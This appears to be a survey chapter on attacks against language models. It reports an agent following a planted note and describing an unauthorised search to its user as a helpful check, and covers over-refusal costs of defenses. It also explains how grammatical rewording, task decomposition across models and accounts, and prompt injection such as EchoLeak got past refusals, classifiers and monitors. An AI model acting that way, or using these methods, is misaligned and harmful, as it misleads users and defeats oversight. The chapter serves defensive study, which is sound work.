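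Klerings and colleagues then looked for what else refusal depended on. Earlier research had found that a model's tendency to refuse corresponds to a single direction in its internal activity, so researchers can measure the refusal signal as one number. Klerings and colleagues split the activity of the smallest Gemma 2 model into features, patterns that each tend to respond to one kind of text. They calculated which features would raise the refusal signal most and kept those that responded differently to commands and conditional sentences. From these they chose one that an automatically generated description linked to commands.

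In the steering test, the researchers changed the strength of this feature while the model read a request. The model had answered 97 harmful requests across the seven other forms, and it refused all of them when the researchers turned the feature up. As a control, they turned up three random features by the same amount, and the model refused in 18% of cases on average.

The control shows that disturbing the model at random isn't enough to produce this result. It doesn't fully establish that grammar is responsible, because the researchers selected the feature for its effect on refusal and tuned the steering strength to it. A stricter control would use a feature that raises refusal equally but has nothing to do with grammar. Klerings and colleagues did find similar features in two larger models, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1, where turning them up produced refusals in 97% and 98% of cases.

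Turning the feature down had less effect. The model then answered 23 of 100 harmful commands it had previously refused, but only 8 of those answers were harmful. The other 15 gave no dangerous information.

Refusal therefore seems to depend on signs of harm and signs of a command together. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model refuses when the two signals add up to more than 10. A harmful command with a harm signal of 8 and a command signal of 4 reaches 12, so the model refuses. Phrased as a hypothetical, the same request has a command signal of 1 and reaches only 9, so the model answers. The model also answers an everyday command such as "prune the roses", which has a command signal of 4 and no harm signal. It refuses a request with a harm signal of 11 however the request is phrased, which would explain why turning down the command feature often made no difference.

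Some commercial models show a similar gap between identifying harm and refusing. *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests* (Meguimtsop and Acuna, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on requests for help with research misconduct such as making up data. The models identified 91% of the most disguised requests as misconduct when asked to judge them, but refused only about a third when simply given the requests. They also wrongly labeled about one in four legitimate requests as misconduct.

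Meguimtsop and Acuna found that replacing an instruction with a question about whether the act was acceptable raised the refusal rate from 52% to 88%. This does not contradict the finding that questions weaken refusal, because the questions that Klerings and colleagues used still requested the harmful information. A question about acceptability requests only a judgement, so a model can answer it fully by saying no.

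### Safety training with more varied grammar

Klerings and colleagues traced the dependence on commands to the data that developers use to turn a raw language model into a chatbot. In three public collections, commands made up 59% to 87% of the final sentences of users' messages, depending on the collection and the stage of training.

To test whether this causes the problem, they trained three versions of an 8-billion-parameter model. The first had no safety examples, the second had safety examples written only as commands, and the third had them in all eight forms. Safety examples made up about 1% of the training data in the second and third versions. The table gives the share of harmful requests that succeeded at least once in ten tries.

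| Form of request | No safety examples | Commands only | All eight forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command | 38% | 0% | 23% |
| Statement | 27% | 5% | 7% |
| Conditional | 90% | 85% | 8% |
| Noun in place of verb | 68% | 56% | 10% |
| Present-tense question | 69% | 38% | 10% |
| Past-tense question | 86% | 58% | 10% |
| Future-tense question | 76% | 40% | 11% |
| Passive question | 76% | 49% | 13% |

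The more varied examples cut the success rate of conditional requests, previously the worst case, from 85% to 8%. But the rate for plain commands rose from 0% to 23%, making them the new worst case. Klerings and colleagues suggest that the model had fewer safety examples in the form of commands, while the rest of its training still rewarded it for following commands. The model did about as well as before on four tests of general ability.

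This is good evidence that the training data affect which forms a model refuses. It doesn't show that the repair works for forms left out of training, because the third version was tested only on forms it had trained on. Training the second version to refuse commands lowered the success rate of statements from 27% to 5%, but that of conditional requests only from 90% to 85%, so protection can carry over to some new forms much better than to others. A poem or a bureaucratic memo might be even further from the training examples.

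The experiment also used one small model and a tenth of the original training data. Klerings and colleagues think more training data might reduce the new problem with commands. Nobody has shown that the repair works as well on the much larger models that companies sell.

Safety training of this kind can also make a model refuse harmless requests. Andriushchenko and Flammarion had earlier trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse past-tense questions and tested it on harmful topics it hadn't trained on. When refusals made up 2% of the training examples, the attack's success rate fell from 74% to 24%, but the model refused 6% of borderline harmless requests, up from 3%. With 5% refusals, the attack stopped working, but the model refused 22% of the harmless requests. With 30%, it refused 61%.

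Two existing defenses that don't target grammar helped less. One trains a model to stop even after it has begun a harmful answer. For a mid-sized Gemma 2 model, it reduced the worst-case rise only from 25 points to 19. The other disrupts the model's internal activity when it detects harm. It worked well on harmful commands but made the model refuse more harmless requests that resembled harmful ones.

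A developer can also change the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation, which requires no retraining. Meguimtsop and Acuna tested two additions separately. Telling models to assess a request before responding raised refusals of misconduct requests from 58% to 87%, and wrong refusals of legitimate requests from 2% to 6%. Reminding models of the principles of responsible research raised the same rates to 86% and 4%. The requests came from an existing benchmark, so nobody had written them to get around the new instructions. An attacker who adapted to those instructions would probably succeed more often.

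## Harmful projects split into harmless steps

In a decomposition attack, the attacker divides a project that a model would refuse into requests that it accepts, then combines the answers elsewhere. A careful reader can usually recognise a harmful request written as a poem because the whole request is in one message, but no single message in a decomposition attack contains the whole project. Each request looks harmless and is usually statistically typical too, since other people ask for the same thing for their own reasons. The attacker may send the requests in one conversation or spread them over several conversations, accounts or models.

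### One salary from two averages

Suppose a company's chatbot is allowed to give the average pay of any group of five or more employees, but must never reveal one person's salary. A manager asks for the average pay of a six-person team and gets £50,000. She then asks for the average pay of the five members who work in London and gets £46,000. The team earns 6 × £50,000 = £300,000 in total and the five Londoners earn 5 × £46,000 = £230,000, so the sixth member earns £70,000.

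Both answers follow the rule, and anyone preparing a budget might want either figure. Write $N$ for the set of facts needed to work out the forbidden result and $A_i$ for the facts in the $i$-th answer. With $k$ answers, the attack works when

$$N \subseteq A_1 \cup \cdots \cup A_k, \quad \text{although} \quad N \not\subseteq A_i \text{ for every } i.$$

Checking requests one at a time can only show that no single answer contains everything a harmful project needs. Reading each question more carefully doesn't help, because neither question is about the person in Leeds. Reviewing whole conversations can also miss the project if two colleagues each ask one question and share the answers, because each conversation contains only half of what they need.

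### The 2025 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected hackers using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into other organisations' computers. (An agent is a model that uses software tools and can carry out many steps by itself.) Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

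The attackers' software divided each operation into technical tasks and gave them to separate instances of Claude. Each task looked legitimate by itself. The software tracked the overall operation and collected the results. The attackers also told Claude it was running defensive tests for a legitimate cybersecurity firm.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign, such as whether to move from exploring a network to breaking in. Claude mistakenly reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as secret discoveries, so the attackers had to check its results.

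Anthropic eventually detected the sustained activity. Over the next ten days, it banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It also improved its cyberattack classifiers and began developing ways to investigate large operations spread over many sessions.

Outsiders can check little of this account. The report names no victims, gives no technical traces for other defenders to look for, and doesn't explain how Anthropic turned records of activity into a percentage of the work. Ars Technica quoted two sceptical security researchers that November. Dan Tentler doubted that attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else, and Kevin Beaumont said the attackers weren't inventing anything new. The day after publishing the report, Anthropic corrected its summary, which had put the peak at thousands of requests per second.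 The right figure was thousands of requests in total, often several per second.

Even if every detail is right, the case can't show how much the splitting contributed, because the attackers also used a false cover story. Controlled experiments can test splitting by itself.

### A capable model and a willing one

*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) tested pairings of a capable model that refused harmful requests with a weaker model that was more willing to comply. In one experiment, the goal was a working program with a deliberate security flaw. The capable model wrote a sound program from a prompt that didn't mention the flaw, and the weaker model then edited the program to add the flaw. GPT-4 judged the results on 300 such tasks.

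Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B together succeeded 43% of the time. Alone, each succeeded no more than about 3% of the time, even when it did both steps, so splitting the task was not enough without a second model. Working with Claude 3 Opus, Llama 2 13B reached only 4%, while Mixtral 8x7B rose from 25% alone to 31%. Claude 3 Opus wrote only sound programs for its partners to edit, so a safety test for harmful output would not have flagged its part.

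Those models are now old, but later studies found the same weakness in newer ones. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) collected 50 multiple-choice biology questions that safety-trained models refused and weak models got wrong. A weak model broke each question into smaller ones, put those to a strong model and used the replies to choose an answer. GPT-5 got 1.3% of the questions right when asked directly, mostly because it refused them. The best jailbreak tested raised this to 18.7%. Splitting the questions raised it to 45.3%, or 50.6% after the researchers trained the weak model to split harmless questions better.

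The jump from 1.3% overstates the help that the attacker gets. A refusal counts as a wrong answer, but an attacker with a weak model can at least guess. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues therefore define the benefit, or uplift, as

$$\Delta = r_{\text{attack}} - r_{\text{weak}},$$

where $r_{\text{attack}}$ is the success rate of the attack and $r_{\text{weak}}$ is that of the weak model alone, which was close to guessing. If guessing gets 25% right, the uplift with GPT-5 is about 26 percentage points, not 49. The sample is also small, and the "correct" answers are those on which several models agreed.

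The gains seem to come from avoiding refusals. The model o3-mini, which seldom refused, improved only from 78% to 81%. On harmless questions that a model would answer anyway, splitting gave worse results than asking directly, so smaller steps did not help by themselves.

An agent can carry out the steps as well as give advice about them. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026) built 253 harmful tasks for a simulated workplace with databases, shared files and a chat system. A language model split each task into about six steps. The agents received one step at a time with no conversation history, as if each step came from a new account. The table compares this with giving them the whole task at once.

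| Agents | Refused whole task | Refused at least one step | Completed whole task | Completed split task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six agents, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 | 88–96% | 6–17% | at most 2.8% | 43–68% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 24% | 2% | 16% | 32% |

Three guard models that checked the steps one by one labelled about 97% of them safe. Depending on the agent, 68% to 97% of failures on split tasks came from mistakes rather than refusals, so agents that make fewer mistakes may complete more attacks. The program that split the tasks also moved some harmful details from the requests into files, so part of the drop in refusals may come from hiding these details.

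A refusal may also come too late or cover too little. In *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave several models neutral-sounding questions derived from 600 harmful goals. GPT-5.2 refused 2% of them outright and partly refused another 19%, the highest rate of partial refusal in the study. Its answers were still among the more useful once another model combined them.

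The model directing an attack can be much weaker than the models carrying out the steps. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) reports that the open model gpt-oss-120b solved none of a set of hard security exercises by itself. It solved 37% to 40% when it could assign narrow tasks to copies of GPT-5.2, none of which was given the overall goal.

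### Monitors that read the whole conversation

If no single message shows the harm, detecting it requires looking at several messages together. *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks in LLMs with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* (Chen, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) proposes using a second language model to do this during the conversation. After each new message, the monitor reads the conversation so far and assesses whether the tasks together serve a harmful goal.

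Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, rebuilt this monitor with a suspicion score $s$ from 1 to 10. It flags the conversation at the first message $t$ for which

$$s(m_1, m_2, \ldots, m_t) \geq c,$$

where $m_1$ to $m_t$ are the messages so far and $c$ is a threshold. A single-message monitor would use $s(m_t)$ instead. With invented scores for the salary example, each question might get a 2 by itself, while the two together get an 8. If the threshold is 6, only the sequential monitor stops the second answer.

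Chen and colleagues tested their idea on harmful agent tasks that they had split into innocent-looking requests, and had people check the results. The part of the collection that Pramod and colleagues reused has 582 harmful sequences of 3 to 13 requests and 583 harmless ones. Each harmful sequence has a label marking the request at which the goal becomes achievable, and a monitor got credit for any flag up to that point. This scoring is generous, because a monitor got full credit even if it flagged the first request, before there was any evidence of harm.

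In the 2026 re-test, the sequential monitor caught 96% of harmful conversations and a single-message monitor caught 78%, with up to 10% of harmless conversations wrongly flagged.

Reading everything again after each message takes more computation. If all messages are equally long, a monitor reads

$$1 + 2 + \cdots + n = \frac{n(n+1)}{2}$$

message lengths over a conversation of $n$ messages. For 20 messages that is 210, against 20 for a monitor that reads each message once. Small, cheap models offset part of this cost, and software can reuse some of the earlier computation.

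A monitor could reduce its work further by reading only the most recent messages, but Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues point out that an attacker can then send harmless filler until the monitor no longer sees the early steps. Chen and colleagues found that unrelated harmless requests between the steps made the harmful goal harder to recognise, even when the monitor read every message.

### Steps in other accounts

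A sequential monitor can evaluate only the conversation it receives, so if the two colleagues ask their salary questions from separate accounts, each conversation scores 2 and neither triggers an alarm.

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues tested a monitor on real security exercises. At modest false-positive rates, it caught nearly every attack whose steps were all in one conversation, but only about 20% of those spread over separate conversations. They and others have since built monitors that compare accounts.

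Comparing accounts can reveal a split project only if something connects the accounts. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, prove this using two hypothetical cases. In both, three accounts each request one piece of a harmful project. In the first, one person controls all three accounts and combines the answers. In the second, the accounts belong to strangers. The service receives the same messages in the same order in both cases, so any monitor that relies on those messages must make the same decisions, either letting the attacker through or turning the strangers away. A more capable monitor has the same problem because the messages don't show whether one person controls the accounts. Payment details or verified identities could show this.

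Requests that belong to the same project may be hard to connect by their wording. Liao and colleagues give the example of someone who plans to sell fake concert tickets and asks separately about security features on tickets, printing images at home, photographs for online listings and resale sites. These questions seem to have little in common. To connect them, a service would also have to keep and search its users' old conversations, which raises problems of privacy and consent.

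A provider cannot monitor requests sent to another company. In the experiments with pairs of models, the weaker model could run on the attacker's own computer, so the step that turns harmless answers into something harmful may leave no record with any provider.

### The cost to other users

Blocking a step also blocks the people who want the same answer for a good reason. Suppose an attack needs one particular answer and 20 other users request the same thing that week. If the service can't tell the 21 requests apart and blocks a random tenth of them, the attack fails a tenth of the time, and on average two legitimate users get a refusal. In general, if there are $D$ matching legitimate requests and the service is willing to refuse $B$ of them, an attacker who tries once succeeds with probability

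$$1 - \frac{B}{D}.$$

This is the simplest case of a result that Sun, Zhao and colleagues prove. Here the attacker has a 90% chance of succeeding, which rises to 99% if the attacker can ask again after a refusal and the service decides independently each time. An attack that needs several answers fails if any one is missing, so the service does best to block the step that the fewest other people need.

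Sun, Zhao and colleagues tested defenses on 91 harmful programming tasks and 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces of functionality. They counted a defense as usable if it refused at most 1% of these matching requests and at most 0.5% of unrelated ones. On kinds of task that were new to the defenses, at least 99% of attacks succeeded at the first attempt against every usable defense, and all succeeded by the second. A version of Chen and colleagues' cumulative monitor cut the success rate to 2.5%, but it refused 65% of the matching harmless requests.

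Defenses did better when the steps were rarer in harmless traffic. With only one matching harmless request for each attack request, the cumulative monitor could stay within the limits and hold the attack success rate to 40% on the first attempt, but the rate rose to 84% with five attempts. The tasks and traffic were artificial, so the figures for a real service could be quite different.

A refusal rate of 65% for matching requests doesn't mean that most users would notice. The same monitor refused only 0.075% of unrelated requests. If one harmless request in a thousand matched a step in some attack, the overall refusal rate would be

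$$0.001 \times 64.73\% + 0.999 \times 0.075\% \approx 0.14\%.$$

Nearly half of those refusals would fall on that one request in a thousand. The model could refuse two out of three requests from someone whose job is to test their own company's security. Simpler filters can also burden such users. *TwinGate* (2026) cites evidence that checks on single messages wrongly flag complicated legitimate projects while missing harmful ones that an attacker has spread across several messages.

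## Ordinary messages and data that misdirect AI agents

In indirect prompt injection, someone other than the user puts text into material that an AI system will read, such as an email or a web page, and the text changes what the system does for its user. The user is usually the victim, unlike in the attacks that used poems and split projects, which came from users who wanted harmful help. In direct prompt injection, users themselves try to override a developer's instructions.

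The attack is possible because a language model receives instructions and information through the same channel. When an employee asks an assistant to summarise her inbox, the model receives the developer's rules, her request and the emails as one sequence of tokens. Developers can label the parts and train the model to obey only some of them, but the model still has to judge what each sentence is for. It can't disregard every instruction in an email, because if she asks what she has to do before Friday, the answer consists of instructions that other people sent her.

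The damage an injection can do depends on what the agent can access. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI security, warns against giving one agent private data, text from strangers and a way to send data out. An email assistant has the first two by default.

### Text that people cannot see

Some attackers hide their instructions from human readers. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports on a phishing campaign that the security company Barracuda described on 7 October 2026. The email looked like internal correspondence and came from a public-sector domain, which helped it pass filters based on the sender's reputation. It carried a password-protected attachment that led to malware or stolen passwords, along with invisible text that could make the recipient's AI assistant present the message as legitimate or urgent. Barracuda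 didn't say how widespread the campaign was.

Barracuda found four common ways to hide such text: comments in the email's code, styling that makes words invisible, encoded data and characters with no width. Software can easily find all four by comparing what an email contains with what it displays. Some harmless newsletters also contain hidden text, but an assistant loses little by deleting it. Barracuda recommends removing hidden elements before an email reaches an AI system, although this doesn't stop visible instructions that read like normal business messages.

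### EchoLeak

The best-documented case is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's office software. When an employee asks Copilot a question, it searches her emails, files and chats and adds relevant passages to the model's input. An outsider who can't use a company's Copilot can therefore still get text into that input by emailing an employee. Aim Labs, a security company's research group, found that one email could make Copilot send out confidential data without the employee clicking on anything.

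*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes how Aim Labs got past a Microsoft classifier that checked incoming text for prompt injections. Aim Labs worded the instructions in an email as if they were for its recipient and never mentioned AI, assistants or Copilot. Office messages often tell people to gather documents, so a classifier looking for commands to a machine had little to detect. Some later accounts describe the instructions as hidden text, but in Ravia's account they were disguised by their wording.

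Getting past the classifier was only the first step. Several other things had to go wrong:

- Copilot had to retrieve the email when the employee asked about something else. Aim Labs wrote a long email that covered many workplace topics, so that it would seem relevant to many questions.
- The model had to follow the instructions, pick out sensitive information and put it into a web address in its answer.
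- Copilot normally removed links to outside sites from its answers, but its filter missed an alternative way of writing them.
- The employee's browser had to open the address by itself. Browsers do this for images, so the answer contained an image instead of a link to click.
- The browser would load images only from approved sites. One approved Microsoft service would fetch other addresses on request, and so passed the data on.

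The email also contained an instruction not to mention it, so the answer wouldn't show where the problem had come from.

The attack could have leaked anything in the model's input, including the chat history, emails and files Copilot had retrieved, and the names of the user and the organisation. It couldn't reach files Copilot hadn't loaded. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* gives the flaw a severity score of 9.3, in the critical range.

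According to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025, and both Aim Labs and Microsoft made it public on 11 June. Microsoft had fixed it on its own servers in May, so customers didn't have to install anything. Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used the flaw in a real attack, and Ravia reports that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected. Copilot later began removing images and the overlooked kind of link from outside emails.

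Willison points out that researchers had already found leaks similar to EchoLeak in a dozen products. Those leaks typically required a user to click a link or point the chatbot at a malicious page. EchoLeak was new in that it required only ordinary use of Copilot.

The case also shows that stacking filters may do little to stop a patient attacker. If four checks each independently stop 90% of attacks, only one attack in 10,000 gets past all four. But Aim Labs worked on the checks one at a time until it had a way past each, and those bypasses would have kept working until Microsoft blocked them.

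The email looked harmless to the classifier, but a person who read to the end would have found the same odd request under one heading after another. Ravia thinks the real warning sign was that a message from outside the company referred to private information elsewhere in the model's input. A check for such references wouldn't depend on whether the text mentions AI, but it could also flag the many legitimate emails that refer to internal documents.

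### Prompt injection as social engineering

AI companies now compare such attacks to social engineering, which means manipulating people into giving up information or access. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* defines prompt injection as a form of social engineering specific to conversational AI. Fortune (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying that prompt injection, like online scams, will probably never be fully solved.

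OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes how prompt injections have changed. Early injections could be blunt commands on a web page. As models got better at resisting those, attackers began to supply a plausible context and a reason to comply. One example is an email about a company reorganisation that outside researchers tested on ChatGPT in 2025. It mixed a request for an employee's details with routine tasks and claimed that the recipient's assistant was authorised to process them. When the user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails about a new employee process, the attack worked 50% of the time.

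Unlike the EchoLeak email, this one openly mentioned an assistant, so a filter could in principle have looked for that. OpenAI reports that filters placed between an agent and the outside world don't usually catch fully developed attacks of this kind. To recognise one, a filter has to detect that a claim is false, often without the necessary facts. The email's style, for example, doesn't show whether the company has allowed the assistant to send personal details to a "compliance" system.

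The Decoder calls the comparison with scams misleading, and it is inaccurate in at least one respect. Unlike a con artist, who can't rehearse on an exact copy of the victim, an attacker can often test a message on the same model many times and then send the version that works to everyone who uses that model. The comparison is more useful as advice to designers. A company limits the refunds its support staff can give because it doesn't assume they will see through every lie, and OpenAI wants similar limits on agents.

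### What injection detectors miss and what they block

*PIDS-Bench* tests how well detectors tell injections from harmless text. Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, evaluated seven detectors, three of which they trained themselves. Their headline measure was the $F_1$ score,

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

where $P$ is the share of flagged texts that really are attacks and $R$ is the share of attacks that the detector flags. A perfect detector scores 1. Their best one, built on a language model called DeBERTa, scored 0.988 on new examples from the same sources as its training data. It wrongly flagged only 1.2% of the harmless ones.

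They then ran the same detector on 1,472 harmless texts that resemble attacks, such as explanations of security flaws and discussions of how to write instructions for a chatbot, and it flagged 38% of them. Shire and Kim had written 600 of the texts to be difficult, but it still flagged 31% of the 872 from public collections. Mislabelled attacks can't explain much of this, since a second person who checked 200 of the texts agreed with the first person's labels for 199 of them.

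The table shows the four detectors that Shire and Kim took from elsewhere. The last two columns give false-positive rates. For the final column, the researchers put harmless texts into a data format, surrounded them with other text, or added an official-looking opening.

| Detector | Attacks missed | Harmless text resembling attacks | Harmless text in a new format |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI, standard threshold | 14% | 22% | 45% |
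| ProtectAI, very low threshold | 9% | 32% | 66% |
| DeBERTa-PI | 6% | 80% | 100% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 63% | 15% | 33% |
| Llama Guard 3-1B | 58% | 18% | 22% |

In the two ProtectAI rows, lowering the threshold reduced missed attacks from 14% to 9% but raised false alarms on the difficult harmless texts from 22% to 32%. PromptGuard 2 and Llama Guard raised fewer false alarms, but they missed more than half of the attacks. Both had learned to detect a wider range of harmful text, not injections in particular.

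Shire and Kim also tried every threshold for the three detectors they had trained. No threshold met both of their targets, an $F_1$ of at least 0.95 and false alarms on no more than 10% of the difficult texts from public collections. The DeBERTa detector's false-alarm rate got down to 23% on average, and the other two detectors' rates got down to 24% and 28%.

Adjusting the threshold helps so little because many harmless texts get very high scores. In one training run, the DeBERTa detector gave 63% of the difficult harmless texts a score of 0.1 or less, and 32% a score of 0.9 or more. Any threshold high enough to let the second group through would also let through many attacks. Shire and Kim suspect that the detectors learned to respond to security vocabulary and the form of a command, which would be another shortcut, but they didn't test this directly. Extra training on harmless examples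 like the 600 they had written nearly eliminated false alarms on those texts, but left most of the false alarms on the public ones.

New subject matter caused different failures. One detector, based on the language model DistilBERT, caught at least 99% of attacks worded for medicine, law or finance but only 44% of those worded for programming. It also flagged about 25% of harmless legal texts, though this rate varied widely between training runs. A simpler detector based on word counts caught 92% of the programming attacks but also flagged 25% of the harmless legal texts. Testing either detector only on general text would have missed these failures.

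All these false-positive rates come from unusually difficult texts, so they don't measure how often a detector would interrupt ordinary work. The detection rates may overstate how well the detectors work, because the attacks were fixed in advance and the best detectors had trained on material from the same sources. More than half of the attacks openly told a model to drop its instructions, gave it a role to play, or used encoded text. An email like EchoLeak's, which an attacker had reworded until the detector accepted it, would be a harder test.

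### Rates on recent models

Models have become better at resisting injections that reach them. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports OpenAI's figures from August 2026, in which GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks. Indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time on Sol, 3.32% on Terra and 2.94% on Luna, the other two models in the series. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13% of indirect attacks and GPT-6 Luna 95.80%, citing a blog's analysis of OpenAI's documentation.

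Anthropic's models also improved. In a test of adaptive attacks on programming agents, the attack success rate fell from 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 0.41% for Claude Fable 5, according to Anthropic documentation cited by the consultancy Digital Applied (2026). Anthropic later described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model so far on an external test of indirect injection.

The companies used different attacks and tasks, so readers can't use these figures to rank their models. Success rates also depend on the attacker. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red, a model it trained to find injections, succeeded in 84% of test scenarios against the older GPT-5.1, while human testers succeeded in 13%.

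Repeated attempts raise the chance of success, as they did for past-tense requests. With 20 independent emails, the chance of at least one success would be 54% at a success rate of 3.77% per email, and 8% at 0.41%. Real attempts aren't independent, since a model that resists one email will often resist a similar one. A successful injection also causes harm only if the agent has something worth stealing or misusing.

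Isolated failures still occur in realistic settings. Reco, a security company, planted a fake internal note in a customer record and gave the record to a sales agent running Claude Fable 5. The agent had instructions to treat such records only as data, but it followed the note and searched for another company's deals, describing the search to the user as a helpful check. This was a vendor's own demonstration, so it shows that the failure can happen but not how often. Microsoft advises organisations to assume that indirect injection is inevitable and design their systems to contain it.

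### Market data with no command in it

In *Market Signal Injection*, Lee and Park (2026) studied attacks that, unlike all the injections above, contain no instruction, not even a disguised one. They had language models set prices in a simulated market and changed only how one model received its market information. A real attacker might do this through a service that supplies price data or commentary, but Lee and Park found no evidence that anyone does.

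In the main experiments, two firms sold similar products for 300 rounds. Each unit cost a dollar to make, and each firm's agent was instructed to maximise long-run profit. The agents received recent prices, their own profits and the exact formula for demand. Lee and Park altered one agent's input by changing the format of prices (for example, from 1.47 to 147 cents), changing the order in which the firms appeared, or adding a sentence of market commentary.

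The commentary had the largest effects. The most damaging sentence simply reported a stagnating market with weakening demand. Lee and Park measured the outcome with an index,

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar{\pi}-\pi_C}{\pi_M-\pi_C},$$

where $\bar{\pi}$ is the firms' average profit over the last 50 rounds. $\pi_C$ is their profit if each sets its best price against the other, about 22 cents per round, and $\pi_M$ is their profit if they jointly charge the most profitable price, about 34 cents. For Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, the sentence lowered $\Delta$ from −0.15 to −3.84. In money, a profit of 21 cents became a loss of 22.

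The table converts the published index values into average profit per firm, in cents per round. The last two columns show the results of two defenses against the same sentence.

| Model | No attack | With the sentence | Sentence removed | Limits on price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 21 | −22 | 26 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9 | −23 | 20 | 3 |
| Mistral 7B | 10 | −21 | 6 | 2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2 | −6 | 6 | 1 |
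| GPT-4o | 29 | 1 | 23 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 29 | 0 | 29 | 5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31 | 18 | 29 | 10 |

The attack also harmed the other firm, whose agent received no altered data. When the targeted agent cut its price, the other firm's agent cut its own by 83% to 99% as much. A firm that attacked a competitor this way would therefore probably lose money too, while customers would pay less.

An obvious objection is that a sensible manager should react to news of weakening demand. Lee and Park answer that demand was fixed in their simulation and that the agents had its formula. Their equations support a stronger answer. A firm's best price in a round is

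$$p = 1 + \frac{0.25}{1-q},$$

where $q$ is the share of potential customers who buy from it. In normal competition $q$ is about 0.47, which gives a price of $1.47. If demand weakened until almost nobody bought, $q$ would approach zero and the best price would fall to $1.25, but no further. A loss of 22 cents means that both firms were charging about 57 cents, assuming they charged the same. No belief about weak demand makes it profitable to sell a product for 57 cents when it costs a dollar to make.

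Lee and Park also inserted neutral sentences, such as a remark that firms set prices each round, to check whether adding any sentence would confuse the models. None of the nine comparisons showed a clear effect, although the neutral sentences taken together lowered profits somewhat for Llama. The news of stagnation had a far larger effect in all three models they checked.

The exact sizes of these effects are uncertain. Some of the models set poor prices even without an attack, and Llama's normal profit was about 9 cents in the main experiment but 31 cents in the runs for the neutral sentences. Most of the models are also old or small by the standards of late 2026. However, larger models weren't reliably more resistant. Among the Qwen models, the effect on $\Delta$ rose from 0.72 to 1.39 between the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions, then fell to 0.35 for the largest.

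Changing only how numbers were written gave less predictable results. Different formats raised the profits of the Llama model in the table by about 15 cents on average, but writing prices out in words lowered GPT-4o mini's profit from 29 cents to about 20. Some formats also rounded prices or showed extra digits, so the agent didn't always receive the same information.

Removing the commentary restored most or all of the lost profit for every model in the table. The commentary was easy to remove here because it was labeled, but in a real market the same rule would delete useful news. The other defense kept prices between $1.00 and $2.50 and limited changes to 15% per round. It prevented sales below cost but left most firms with little profit, and Claude Haiku 4.5 earned less with it than without it.

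Lee and Park also detected the altered inputs from the models' internal activity, using simple probes that separated them perfectly from normal inputs in all 11 comparisons. But they had trained the probes on the same alterations, and the probes can't distinguish a false report of weak demand from a true one.

Lee and Park warn that a perplexity filter may not pass every price in a normal format. A language model may assign much higher perplexity to one valid format than to another, depending on how it splits the text into tokens, so the perplexity has to be measured with a particular model. For example, one of their own formats spelled prices out in words and began 1.47 with "one dollars", which is clear but odd English.

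## Irrelevant sentences that change a model's answer

The remark about a stagnating market misled pricing agents because it seemed relevant to their task. Irrelevant text can also cause models to fail. In one experiment, some models made more mistakes on mathematics problems when researchers added sentences such as a fact about cats. In another, researchers gave automated judges almost empty answers, such as a lone colon, and the judges marked many of them correct. All these inputs appear harmless in meaning. The cat sentence is fluent English, though few people would put it in a mathematics problem, and a lone colon is a statistically unusual answer to any question.

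### The search for distracting sentences

In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) looked for sentences that would mislead reasoning models, which write out many steps before they answer. Attacking such a model directly is slow and expensive, so they searched on a cheaper model, DeepSeek V3. They started with 2,000 problems and dropped the 382 that V3 got wrong without any added text. For each remaining problem, GPT-4o proposed text to add before or after it and checked that the problem's meaning stayed the same. If V3 still answered correctly, GPT-4o tried again, up to 20 times. The search produced wrong answers to 574 of the 1,618 problems (35%).

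The researchers then gave these 574 altered problems to DeepSeek R1, a stronger reasoning model, which appeared to get about 114 of them wrong. They checked these errors by hand and found that only 60% of the altered problems still meant the same as the originals, so GPT-4o's check had missed many changes. They also solved the altered problems themselves and found that R1's answer was actually wrong for about 80% of those that had kept their meaning. That leaves roughly 55 clearly successful attacks out of 114.

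From these successes, the researchers took three sentences that could be added to any problem: advice to save at least a fifth of one's earnings, a remark that cats sleep for most of their lives, and a question suggesting an approximate answer.

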